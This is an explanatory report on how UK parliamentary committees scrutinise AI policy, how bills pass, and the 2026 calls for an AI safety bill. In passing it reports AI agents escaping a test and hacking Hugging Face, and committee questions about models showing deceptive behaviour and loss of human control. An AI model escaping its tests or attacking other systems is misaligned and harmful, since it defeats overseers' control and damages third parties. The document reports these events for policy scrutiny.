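# Parliamentary scrutiny of AI law and the calls for a dedicated AI safety bill

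## What is parliamentary scrutiny, and how does an AI law come about?

Parliamentary scrutiny is the examination of a government's policies, spending and proposed laws by members of the legislature. In the United Kingdom, these members are MPs, who sit in the elected House of Commons, and peers, who sit in the unelected House of Lords. They question ministers, hold debates, go through bills clause by clause, and serve on select committees, which are cross-party groups that investigate a subject and publish reports on it.

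AI has become a regular subject for these committees. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Two months later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out ten gaps in the safeguards around frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Labour, the governing party, holds more seats than any other party on both committees, yet by early December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill. Committees can ask for a law, but ministers largely decide which bills get parliamentary time.

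### Who sits on select committees

Every government department has a Commons select committee that examines its spending, policies and administration. These departmental committees have up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, and their party balance roughly matches that of the House. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee, for instance, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains in *Select committees* that ministers, their parliamentary aides and whips (the party managers who organise votes) cannot join. Former ministers can join.

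Select committee chairs have some independence from their own party's leaders because the whole House elects most of them. Under the rules described in the Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019), the parties divide the chairs in proportion to their seats. For most chairs, MPs then vote by secret ballot among candidates from the party concerned. Since 2010 the parties have also agreed to elect their ordinary committee members, whom the whips previously chose.

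When a prime minister rearranges the departments, the Commons usually rearranges its committees to match. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and merged its responsibilities into a larger business department (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*). The BIST Committee shadows that department. But AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). So the MPs who wrote the November report shadow a department that does not run the institute at the centre of it. This probably matters less than it might, because committees can report on matters beyond their immediate remit. In a September letter from the Cabinet Office to the committee's chair,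 the AI minister also said that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October (Narayan, 2026).

Lords committees are organised by subject rather than by government department. Some cover a broad field and continue from one session to the next (sessions are parliamentary working periods, usually about a year long). Special inquiry committees examine a single question and report within about a year. Peers have run one on AI in general and another on AI in weapons.

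A joint committee has members from both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) has up to six from each, and it cannot hold formal proceedings unless at least two from each House attend. Its twelve members in September 2026 were six Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party group. In the JCHR's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Lord Alton, who chaired its first hearing on AI, described the committee's mandate as looking at the impact of legislation and policies on human rights in the UK. That covers both police use of facial recognition and employers' use of software to monitor staff, which helps explain why the JCHR asked for a law covering AI across its uses while the BIST Committee concentrated on the most powerful models.

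The Commons Liaison Committee consists mainly of the chairs of the other committees, and it is the one that questions the prime minister. Burnham used his appearance on 30 November 2026 to argue that humans must always keep control over AI systems, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. (The Lords has a Liaison Committee too, but it deals with the Lords' own committees.)

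### What a committee can and cannot do

A committee normally starts an inquiry by publishing terms of reference and inviting written evidence. It then questions witnesses, mostly in public, and agrees a report with recommendations. The JCHR opened its AI inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions before reporting fourteen months later. Committees can also hire outside experts by the day, and the JCHR had the legal scholar Karen Yeung as its specialist adviser.

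Committees have the formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", but it is rather weak in practice. A committee cannot use it to compel ministers to attend, nor other MPs or peers (with one exception, for the committee on MPs' standards). It can summon private citizens, including company executives, but the Institute for Government notes that it is generally accepted that committees cannot enforce a summons. They rely on goodwill and the embarrassment a refusal would cause. Some reformers want Parliament to make contempt a criminal offence, which would make a summons enforceable but would also involve judges in the running of Parliament, which both Houses have historically avoided.

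A select committee cannot pass a bill or order a minister to introduce one, but it can obtain an answer from the government. The government has undertaken to reply in writing within two months of a report's publication "when possible", though it may ask the committee for more time. The committee can publish this reply, known as the government response, with its own comments, or call further witnesses if the reply is inadequate.

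The two-month deadline is a convention, and there is no penalty for missing it. Governments often take longer, according to the Institute for Government, and a reply that arrives on time can still reject every recommendation. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) wrote in *AI & Human Rights* that the JCHR could expect its answer by 14 November 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group, later wrote in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments". The BIST Committee published its report on 18 November, so its two months end on 18 January 2027.

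A committee's influence therefore depends on persuasion. Chairs usually try to get every member to back a report, because ministers find it harder to dismiss a unanimous cross-party finding as opposition politics. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for an election, and any draft report that members have not agreed by then goes unpublished unless their successors decide to revive it.

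### From policy proposal to Act

A government bill begins in a department, where officials develop a policy. Ministers may publish a Green Paper, which presents early ideas for public discussion, or a White Paper, which usually contains firmer proposals, and they may hold a consultation. Specialist government lawyers then draft the bill on the department's instructions. Meanwhile, the department has to win a place for the bill in the government's legislative programme, so an AI bill would have to compete with other departments' bills before any MP saw it. *The Legislative Process* (2005), an older guide, explains that a department must normally ask for space in the timetable the year before its bill will be ready.

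Ministers can also publish the text as a draft bill before they formally introduce it. A select committee, or a joint committee set up for the purpose, then takes evidence on the draft and recommends changes. This stage is optional and adds months, but it is the best opportunity most committee members get to influence the wording of a law while ministers can still easily change course. The case for it is obvious when a bill's definitions will be hard to get right.

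Each session opens with a King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. The May 2026 speech contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. Ministers can still introduce bills that the speech did not mention, but it is the best public guide to what they intend. The BIST Committee asked for its AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If the current session lasts about a year, the next King's Speech would be around May 2027.

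A bill can start in either House. For one that starts in the Commons, the stages set out in the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* run as follows:

- **First reading.** A clerk reads out the short title and the government publishes the text. There is no debate.
- **Second reading.** MPs debate the principle of the bill and vote on it. They last defeated a government bill at this stage in 1986. They then approve a timetable for the remaining stages.
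- **Committee stage.** Usually a small committee goes through the text clause by clause. The whole House does this work for constitutional bills and the most controversial ones.
- **Report stage.** Any MP can propose further amendments, and the Speaker chooses which ones the House will consider.
- **Third reading.** MPs take a final vote, often on the same day.

The bill then goes through the same stages in the Lords, where debating time is unlimited and peers can discuss every proposed amendment. If the two Houses disagree, the bill passes back and forth between them, a process nicknamed ping-pong, until they agree on one text. The bill becomes an Act when the monarch gives Royal Assent.

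Peers can delay a bill, but they can seldom block it. Under the Parliament Act 1911, the Commons can pass an identical bill again in the following session and send it for Royal Assent without the Lords' agreement. By convention, peers also let a bill through second reading if it carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of AI developers, so the convention would presumably cover a bill to introduce it.

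Select committees and public bill committees do different jobs in the Commons. A select committee lasts for a whole parliament, chooses its own inquiries and writes recommendations. A public bill committee is set up to handle the committee stage of a single bill, and usually has 17 members, according to UK Parliament's *Public bill committees*. It often begins by hearing witnesses, then works through the text line by line, votes on each amendment and clause, and disbands. Members of the BIST Committee, a select committee, can argue that a regulator should be able to pause a dangerous training run, but MPs can vote to grant or reject that power only through a clause in a bill already before Parliament.

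Even then, ministers have most of the power. Public bill committees mirror party strength in the House, "so there is always a government majority", according to UK Parliament's *General Committees (including Public Bill Committees)*. That is usually true, but it may not hold when no party has a majority in the House. Ministers propose almost all the amendments that succeed. When they like an opposition or backbench idea, they tend to bring it back later in their own wording. For example, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham's ministers announced their own amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, committing them to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The bill was still before Parliament at the start of December 2026.

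### Who controls the timetable

Ministers control legislation mainly through Standing Order No. 14, one of the House of Commons' written rules. Under this rule, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting" (House of Commons, *Arrangement of public business*, 2022), with a few exceptions in each session. Opposition parties choose the business on 20 days, and backbenchers get the equivalent of 35 days, some of them in a side chamber called Westminster Hall. Private members' bills come first on 13 Fridays.

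MPs use the 20 opposition days and 35 backbench days mainly to debate motions, so these days do little for anyone who wants a new law. The standing order expressly excludes private members' bills from backbench time. Even if a majority of MPs voted for a motion that Britain needs an AI safety law, the vote would not create a bill.

A private member's bill is a bill introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. According to UK Parliament's *Stages for PMBs*, it goes through the same stages as a government bill but has far less time to do so. The Commons debates these bills on Fridays, and MPs enter a ballot at the start of the session for the chance to introduce one. From the eighth Friday onwards, bills that have already reached their later stages go ahead of those still waiting for a second reading, so a bill introduced late may never be debated. A peer's bill that passes the Lords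 needs an MP to take charge of it, and then it joins the same queue. A bill that would create a new charge on public funds, as one setting up an AI regulator probably would, also needs a separate money resolution, which only a minister can move.

IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* points out that private members' bills rarely become law. Those that pass generally have the government's support, or at least its tolerance. Sponsors often use these bills to put pressure on ministers or to show what a law could look like. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, did this in November 2023 with a bill to create an AI regulator.

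### The law that already applies to AI

In December 2026 the UK had no general AI Act and no statute written specifically for the developers of frontier models, but existing laws applied to AI. The government's position was that existing regulators should apply these laws in their own fields, which is usually called the sectoral approach. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in February that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", which emphasises how a hospital, bank or employer uses a system over how a company built it. A month earlier Narayan had listed data protection, competition, equality and copyright law among the rules that apply, together with rules for particular sectors. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had amended some of these rules, revising the provisions on automated decisions about people, as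 Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* explains. At least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none worked solely on AI. Three of the most prominent, covering communications, data protection and equality, had no power to refuse or pre-approve a new AI product. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) called the resulting legal landscape "patchy and confused".

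For frontier models, the government relied on AISI, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. AISI's staff test models and research their risks, and the BIST Committee regards them as internationally recognised experts, but AISI is not a regulator and works with developers by agreement. A developer could therefore decline to hand over a model before release, or not disclose an incident, without breaching any duty to AISI. If AISI's scientists judged a model unsafe and the company disagreed, they had no means of stopping the release.

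## How does a committee investigate AI companies and ministers?

A select committee investigates mainly by asking people questions and publishing their answers. It has no laboratory or inspectors, so what it learns about AI depends on who writes in, who turns up and how well its members question them. The JCHR's inquiry into AI and human rights is a good example because it went through all the usual stages.

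### The JCHR's inquiry, step by step

The Joint Committee on Human Rights held its first hearing on AI on 2 July 2025, with academics and lawyers. It then set out terms of reference covering what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as people develop and use AI, and what that might mean for future legislation. The call for written evidence ran from 25 July to 5 September, according to *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a summary by the European civil-society group ECNL of its own submission.

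The committee received more than 70 written submissions. These let members hear from people they have no time to question, but the sample is self-selected. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, said at a later hearing that "a high volume of evidence" favoured a regulator or oversight body just for AI. That is good evidence of what campaigners and specialists wanted, but a rather weak guide to wider opinion.

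The ten oral evidence sessions fell on seven days, so the committee presumably counted some panels separately.

| Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | Academics and lawyers |
| 29 October 2025 | Researchers and a broadcaster, then four campaign groups: Amnesty International UK, Big Brother Watch, Glitch and Privacy International |
| 17 December 2025 | Legal experts and others, on who is liable when AI causes harm |
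| 14 January 2026 | Locai Labs, Good Tech Advisory and LawZero, three smaller AI organisations |
| 21 January 2026 | Google |
| 4 February 2026 | The communications, data protection and equality regulators |
| 25 February 2026 | Meta and Microsoft, then the AI minister |

Because members heard from researchers and campaigners first, they could put the critics' complaints to the big companies, then question the minister knowing what everyone else had said.

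The hearing on 4 February shows how a session runs. Members met in private at 2pm, shortly before the public part began. The chair mentioned in UK Parliament's transcript of the December hearing that they use these private meetings for decisions such as which evidence to publish. Eight of the twelve members attended. Lord Alton, the chair, asked each regulator which AI matters fell within its remit, and then members took turns asking questions. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked what made AI hard to regulate. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, replied that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years.

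Baroness Chakrabarti then compared AI with medicines, which have a specific regulator in every developed country. She asked whether any of the three bodies could refuse approval for a new AI product. It took her two questions to get Stephenson and William Malcolm, of the data protection regulator, to confirm that theirs could not, which is a gap in the law they have to work with.

The transcript went online marked "uncorrected", and witnesses had 14 days to send corrections. Lord Alton also invited them to write in if they had further thoughts about a single regulator.

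After the hearings, committee staff usually draft a report under the chair's direction. Members go through it in private, propose amendments and vote on any points they cannot settle by discussion. In Commons committees the chair votes only to break a tie. The formal minutes record how each member voted, so a reader can check whether a report had everyone's support. Votes are fairly rare, because members have usually negotiated the wording beforehand.

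The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, nearly seven months after its last hearing. By then the country had a new prime minister, the science department no longer existed, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had replaced Lord Alton as chair. OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The committee acknowledged that much had happened since it stopped taking evidence, and that "no report can keep pace" with AI. It took some comfort that Kanishka Narayan, the minister it had questioned in February, was still the AI minister. The delay probably did little damage to its findings on facial recognition or the profiling of prisoners, but evidence about what the newest models can do goes out of date much faster.

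### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The BIST Committee moved much more quickly, agreeing its report on 10 November, exactly four weeks after its main hearing on frontier AI. It could draw on an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce, which it had run under its old name. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that inquiry's last panel, in July, at which MPs questioned Narayan and two other ministers.

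The October hearing came out of a month of public alarm. In mid-September the committee called AISI to give evidence, and its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said that public concern had "multiplied" over the previous week, as LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reported. On 22 September it published letters inviting Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each letter contained ten questions, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The BIST Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gave three examples:

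- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Do they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and signs that human control may be failing?
- What stops competition between companies, or between countries, from driving safety standards down?

Other questions covered AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives should be personally responsible for the releases they approve. The companies had a week to confirm they would attend, and the committee wanted written answers before the hearing, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

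The BIST Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed three panels, starting an hour apart. The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Geoffrey Irving and Aengus Lynch, whom the press described as former AI company employees turned whistleblowers. Four companies sent representatives to the second: Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. The third consisted of officials: Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones from the business department. This order let MPs put the former employees' claims to the companies and then ask officials what they could do about them.

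The companies disagreed about whether they needed a law. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) has one of the fullest accounts. Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious. He wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, and thought voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When asked whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Larter replied that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors.

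Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. But each company has its own safety thresholds, the levels of risk at which it will hold a model back, and each judges whether its own models meet them, as the Society for Computers & Law noted in its summary of the evidence. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI had recently scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment, meaning that it did not reliably behave as its developers intended. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It may well be, but OpenAI still set the threshold, judged its own model against it and decided how to respond.

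De Zoete's evidence on independent testing was the most important of the afternoon. He accepted that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model it considered dangerous, and said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Little confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. MPs also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models and that existing arrangements for incident reporting were fragmented. OpenAI's willingness to accept a legal duty on incident reporting was probably the clearest concession any company made.

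MPs then asked what would happen if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned a company that one of its models was unsafe. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would check immediately and could pause training or deployment. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. However, TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both said a developer may be unable to switch off a model hosted by another company, because it does not always control that model.

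In November 2023 a Lords committee asked Sherman, of Meta, and Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, whether their companies could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. Sherman talked about responsible-use guides and the duties of the businesses that deploy models. Larter did not answer, although PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* said that time was short. A committee got a fairly direct answer nearly three years later, from two different companies.

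The former employees gave evidence mostly about incentives. They questioned the industry's safety culture and described how commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from raising concerns. MPs could get this inside account only from former employees, because current employees would take a considerable risk by giving such evidence in public.

### Getting witnesses to appear

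The committee invited the companies, although some reports said it had summoned them. A summons would have been hard to enforce against anyone, and harder against people outside the country, because Parliament's powers don't extend abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. The MPs could do little but complain, and Facebook sent less senior executives.

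All four AI companies still had reasons to attend. Byrne had published the letters, so people would have known if a company stayed away. Anthropic and OpenAI were already asking for some form of regulation, and a hearing let them make their case in public. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would find it awkward to ignore Parliament. This kind of pressure works best on companies with a reputation or a business to protect in Britain, and would probably do much less to bring in a developer with no British staff.

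A company that accepts an invitation also has a lot of say in whom it sends. Three of the four witnesses on 13 October had jobs in policy, and the fourth, Larter, was a senior director who speaks for Google DeepMind on public policy. No chief executive appeared, nor did anyone whose main job is running safety tests. Policy staff are the right people to ask whether a company would accept a law, but they are much less useful to an MP who wants to know how a particular test works, what it missed, or who argued against a release.

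Parliamentary privilege stops anyone from suing a witness in a British court over what they tell a committee. That protection may not help in an American court, and most of the companies concerned are American, so a former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may still hold back.

Committees can also ask for answers in writing. In October 2025 the Treasury Committee (2025) published replies that AI providers had sent it. After the Hugging Face attack, Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC), wrote to Narayan with a list of questions. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer.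 A letter gives the recipient time to look up details that a witness might not know, but also to polish the answer, and committee members cannot interrupt as they could at a hearing.

### What the evidence is worth

Hearings are good at establishing who has which legal powers. When AISI's director says he cannot stop a release, or a regulator says it cannot veto a product, the speaker is in a position to know and is admitting something that makes them look less effective. Any lawyer can also check the claim. The BIST Committee relies heavily on such admissions in its case for legislation.

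Hearings are much worse at establishing whether a model is safe. Booth-Smith told MPs that "for our deployed models, we think they are safe". He also said that Anthropic's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. Both statements may be true, but the committee could not test either. It could compare them with what AISI or former employees said, but AISI sees only what companies agree to show it, and former employees lose their inside knowledge once they leave. This is a serious limit on the method and an argument for giving somebody a legal right to inspect the models.

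Limited time makes scrutiny harder because a witness can usually get through a difficult question by talking until the next member's turn. On 13 October four companies shared a panel scheduled for about an hour, leaving each perhaps fifteen minutes. At the JCHR's last session, members asked about misinformation, child safety, existential risk, accountability and Britain's AI sovereignty, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. When they asked whether Meta was doing enough about foreign actors and anonymous posting, Sherman replied that Facebook was a "real identity platform" and urged people to think about where their information came from.

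Most members are also not technical specialists, yet they have to question people who work on AI full time. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the JCHR that it employed about 100 technology experts, with around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. A select committee has a small staff who also work on its other inquiries. Outside advisers provide some of the missing expertise. The JCHR's adviser, Karen Yeung, works across the law and computer science departments at the University of Birmingham. Researchers in the House of Commons Library also write briefings, one of which supplied the definition of AI in the JCHR's report, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology summarises research for both Houses.

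This support doesn't prevent every mistake. The JCHR's report describes AI agents as "small, specialised pieces of software". That fits some agents, but the ones that worried MPs in autumn 2026 ran on very large general-purpose models. The mistake probably matters little in a report about discrimination and privacy, but a similar definition in a bill could exclude the systems Parliament most wanted to cover.

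Legislators' lack of technical training matters less for some questions than others. They are reasonably well equipped to debate whether AI is more like electricity or medicines, for example. Baroness Chakrabarti needed no knowledge of machine learning to ask about medicines regulation, and Andrew Breeze of Ofcom thought her comparison was central to the issue. He suggested that if AI is more like electricity, it makes sense to leave it to regulators in each sector, whereas the comparison with pharmaceuticals points towards something more specific.

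A committee's choice of witnesses also affects which problems look urgent and which solutions look obvious. The October witness list contained four former insiders, four of the largest developers and three officials. It included no small British developers, no businesses that only use the models, and no independent researcher to argue that the dangers are exaggerated. The JCHR heard from a wider range of witnesses, but it gave a whole panel to campaign groups, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared at its 2026 sessions.

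Byrne told Wired that the hearing was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, Infobae reported. The day after the hearing, four weeks before his committee agreed its report, he said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". Unlike a judge, a committee chair is a politician and does not have to step aside after making such statements. The evidence also supported him on the disagreement between the companies and on AISI's lack of powers. Still, the hearing was not a neutral investigation that happened to end in a call for legislation. Readers' best protection is that committees publish transcripts and written evidence, so anyone can check whether the conclusions follow.

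### Which committees now cover AI

The abolition of the science department in July 2026 left no single parliamentary committee responsible for AI. SITC continued for a while, and Onwurah wrote to the AI minister as its chair on 4 September. The BIST Committee shadows the business department, but it also questioned AISI and the Cabinet Office in October, when each sent its most senior official.

Other committees take up AI when it touches their own subjects. In January 2026 a Google executive answered questions about intellectual property from the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, as recorded in *AI and copyright* (2026). Eight days later a different Google executive spoke to the JCHR about human rights. The Treasury Committee has corresponded with AI providers, and peers on the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee have also worked on AI. When Burnham appeared before the Commons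 Liaison Committee on 30 November, he read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. In it, AISI warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

One advantage of this arrangement is that a committee on copyright will ask Google things that a committee on human rights might not think of. But the same people can give similar answers to several committees. Sherman, for example, appeared before a Lords committee in 2023, the JCHR in February 2026 and the BIST Committee in October. Committees get round this partly by having each other's members sit in. Onwurah did so when the JCHR questioned Narayan, according to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only two of the JCHR's own MPs attended that session, the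 minimum it needs from the Commons.

The BIST Committee is trying to maintain more regular scrutiny. On 14 October it announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, and counted the previous day's hearing as its first. According to the BIST Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members will compare the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence they collect, including on how companies test their models and report incidents. This gives members legislation to examine in the absence of an AI bill. While the inquiry remains open, they can also recall the same companies and ask what they have done about the promises they made in October.

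## What did earlier committees ask for, and how much of it was done?

Until 2023, the committees that studied AI most closely advised against an AI law. Some later changed their minds, though they disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how much new law it needed. Ministers have had up to eight years to act on these reports, long enough to check what they did.

### Peers advise against an AI law

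The House of Lords appointed a special inquiry committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in June 2017. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with a shared set of ethical principles that could support a law later if needed.

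Some of the committees' witnesses wanted immediate action, but many thought existing law was adequate or that it was too early to tell. The trade body techUK argued that most worries were about data, which data protection law already covered. The Law Society advised waiting to see whether AI exposed any real gaps. The law firm Kemp Little warned that very specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time Parliament passes it. That is a good argument against writing technical rules into an Act, but a much weaker one against an Act that creates a regulator and lets it update the rules.

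The peers also thought many hopes and fears about AI, including those about superintelligent machines, were "out of kilter with reality". They described the real risks as more mundane but still pressing, and focused on data, prejudice, jobs and healthcare. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, because OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model.

The Lords committee advised against a new law on the condition that existing regulators had enough money and powers. It asked ministers to seek advice on this from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. In June, ministers agreed in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that a blanket law would be wrong. They pointed to a £10 million fund for regulators and £9 million for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but did not say whether they would consult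 the National Audit Office. Nearly eight years later, regulators were still telling the JCHR about their budgets.

The peers also complained that Britain counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a much higher bar than other countries set. They wanted a panel of experts to agree a new definition within eight months, but the Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the existing one. In late 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapons, was still asking for a workable definition.

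The peers also asked the government to convene a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Ministers responded with a list of new AI bodies and funding announcements, but neither accepted nor refused the request.

A special inquiry committee disbands after it reports, so the Lords Liaison Committee checked on progress in December 2020. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) summarises the committee's main complaint, poor coordination within government. The committee agreed with its predecessor on legislation, saying that cross-cutting regulation could not currently deal with the challenges of AI and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. The law firm CMS, in *AI in the UK*, contrasted this with the European Union, where a separate AI law was already being considered.

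The Liaison Committee made several specific requests instead:

- a Cabinet committee to set the direction of AI policy
- a five-year AI strategy
- a government Chief Data Officer
- a training course on AI for regulators, ready by July 2021

The *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) committed the UK Government to very little of this. Ministers said that several departments shared responsibility for AI, that they were considering a strategy, and that discussions among regulators "may result" in a training course. In response to the request for a Chief Data Officer, they named three people they had just appointed to other senior digital jobs.

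### MPs ask for a bill, and peers play down extinction

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) opened its inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI had become a much bigger political subject by the time the committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), at the end of the following August. The report set out twelve challenges for anyone trying to govern AI, ranging from bias, privacy and copyright to existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten human life on a large scale.

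The MPs wanted a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech that November, mainly because they were worried about delay. A general election was due by January 2025, so if the government left the bill out of the speech, there would probably be no new law until well into 2025. By then, the United States and the European Union could have set the rules for everyone else.

The King's Speech on 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply nine days later, when the answer was already clear from the speech. In December, the committee asked Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, whether she expected an AI bill that session, and she said no (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

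Earlier committees did get something smaller than they had asked for. In February 2024 the government described how it would examine gaps in regulators' powers and capacity. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, called this a first step.

That same month the Lords Communications and Digital Committee disagreed with the MPs about both the danger and the law. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), its report, concluded that warnings of human extinction were exaggerated. The committee thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It feared that ministers were too preoccupied with remote dangers and were neglecting economic opportunities and nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. It considered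 extensive new legislation on language models premature, because the technology was too new and a bad law could stifle innovation.

The peers still recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and they noted that nobody had agreed on the warning signs of a sudden and uncontrollable jump in AI capabilities. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want a company to prove that its model will not help people attack a power station. The three-year forecast runs until early 2027, and nothing has refuted it. But the "nearer" dangers now include AI agents escaping from their tests and attacking other companies, which makes it harder to separate the immediate risks from the question of human control.

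Donelan (2024) replied in April, about two weeks after the usual deadline. She agreed that language models would bring great change. The government said binding rules would probably be necessary one day, once ministers understood the risks better.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), was softer than its interim one and did not repeat the demand for a bill by a particular date. MPs agreed it on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) notes that they addressed it to whoever won. They said the next government should "stand ready" to introduce a bill if existing law, regulators and companies' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. They also doubted whether regulators had the capacity to do what ministers expected of them, a worry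 peers had raised in 2018.

Committees' calls for legislation did not grow steadily stronger after that either. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, published *Use of AI in government*, which dealt with old computer systems, poor data, skills shortages and public trust. These are mostly administrative problems, which an AI Act would do little to solve.

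In January 2026 the Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services. It criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what happened while banks and insurers adopted AI quickly, and it called on them to use their existing powers. It wanted regulators to run stress tests for AI-related shocks and publish guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to use a 2023 Act to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under financial regulators' supervision. The committee asked for the guidance to be published and the first suppliers to be brought under supervision by the end of 2026, so in early December ministers and regulators still had a few weeks.

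These committees were still asking for quite different things two years after ChatGPT, so the reports of September and November 2026 were not the culmination of a long consensus. Views had changed since 2018, though. Lord Holmes of Richmond had sat on the Lords committee that thought a blanket AI law inappropriate, but his 2023 bill would have created an AI regulator.

### The promises of January 2025

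SITC waited more than seven months for a response to its final report, largely because of the election. The new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025 and gave the MPs rather more than they had asked for.

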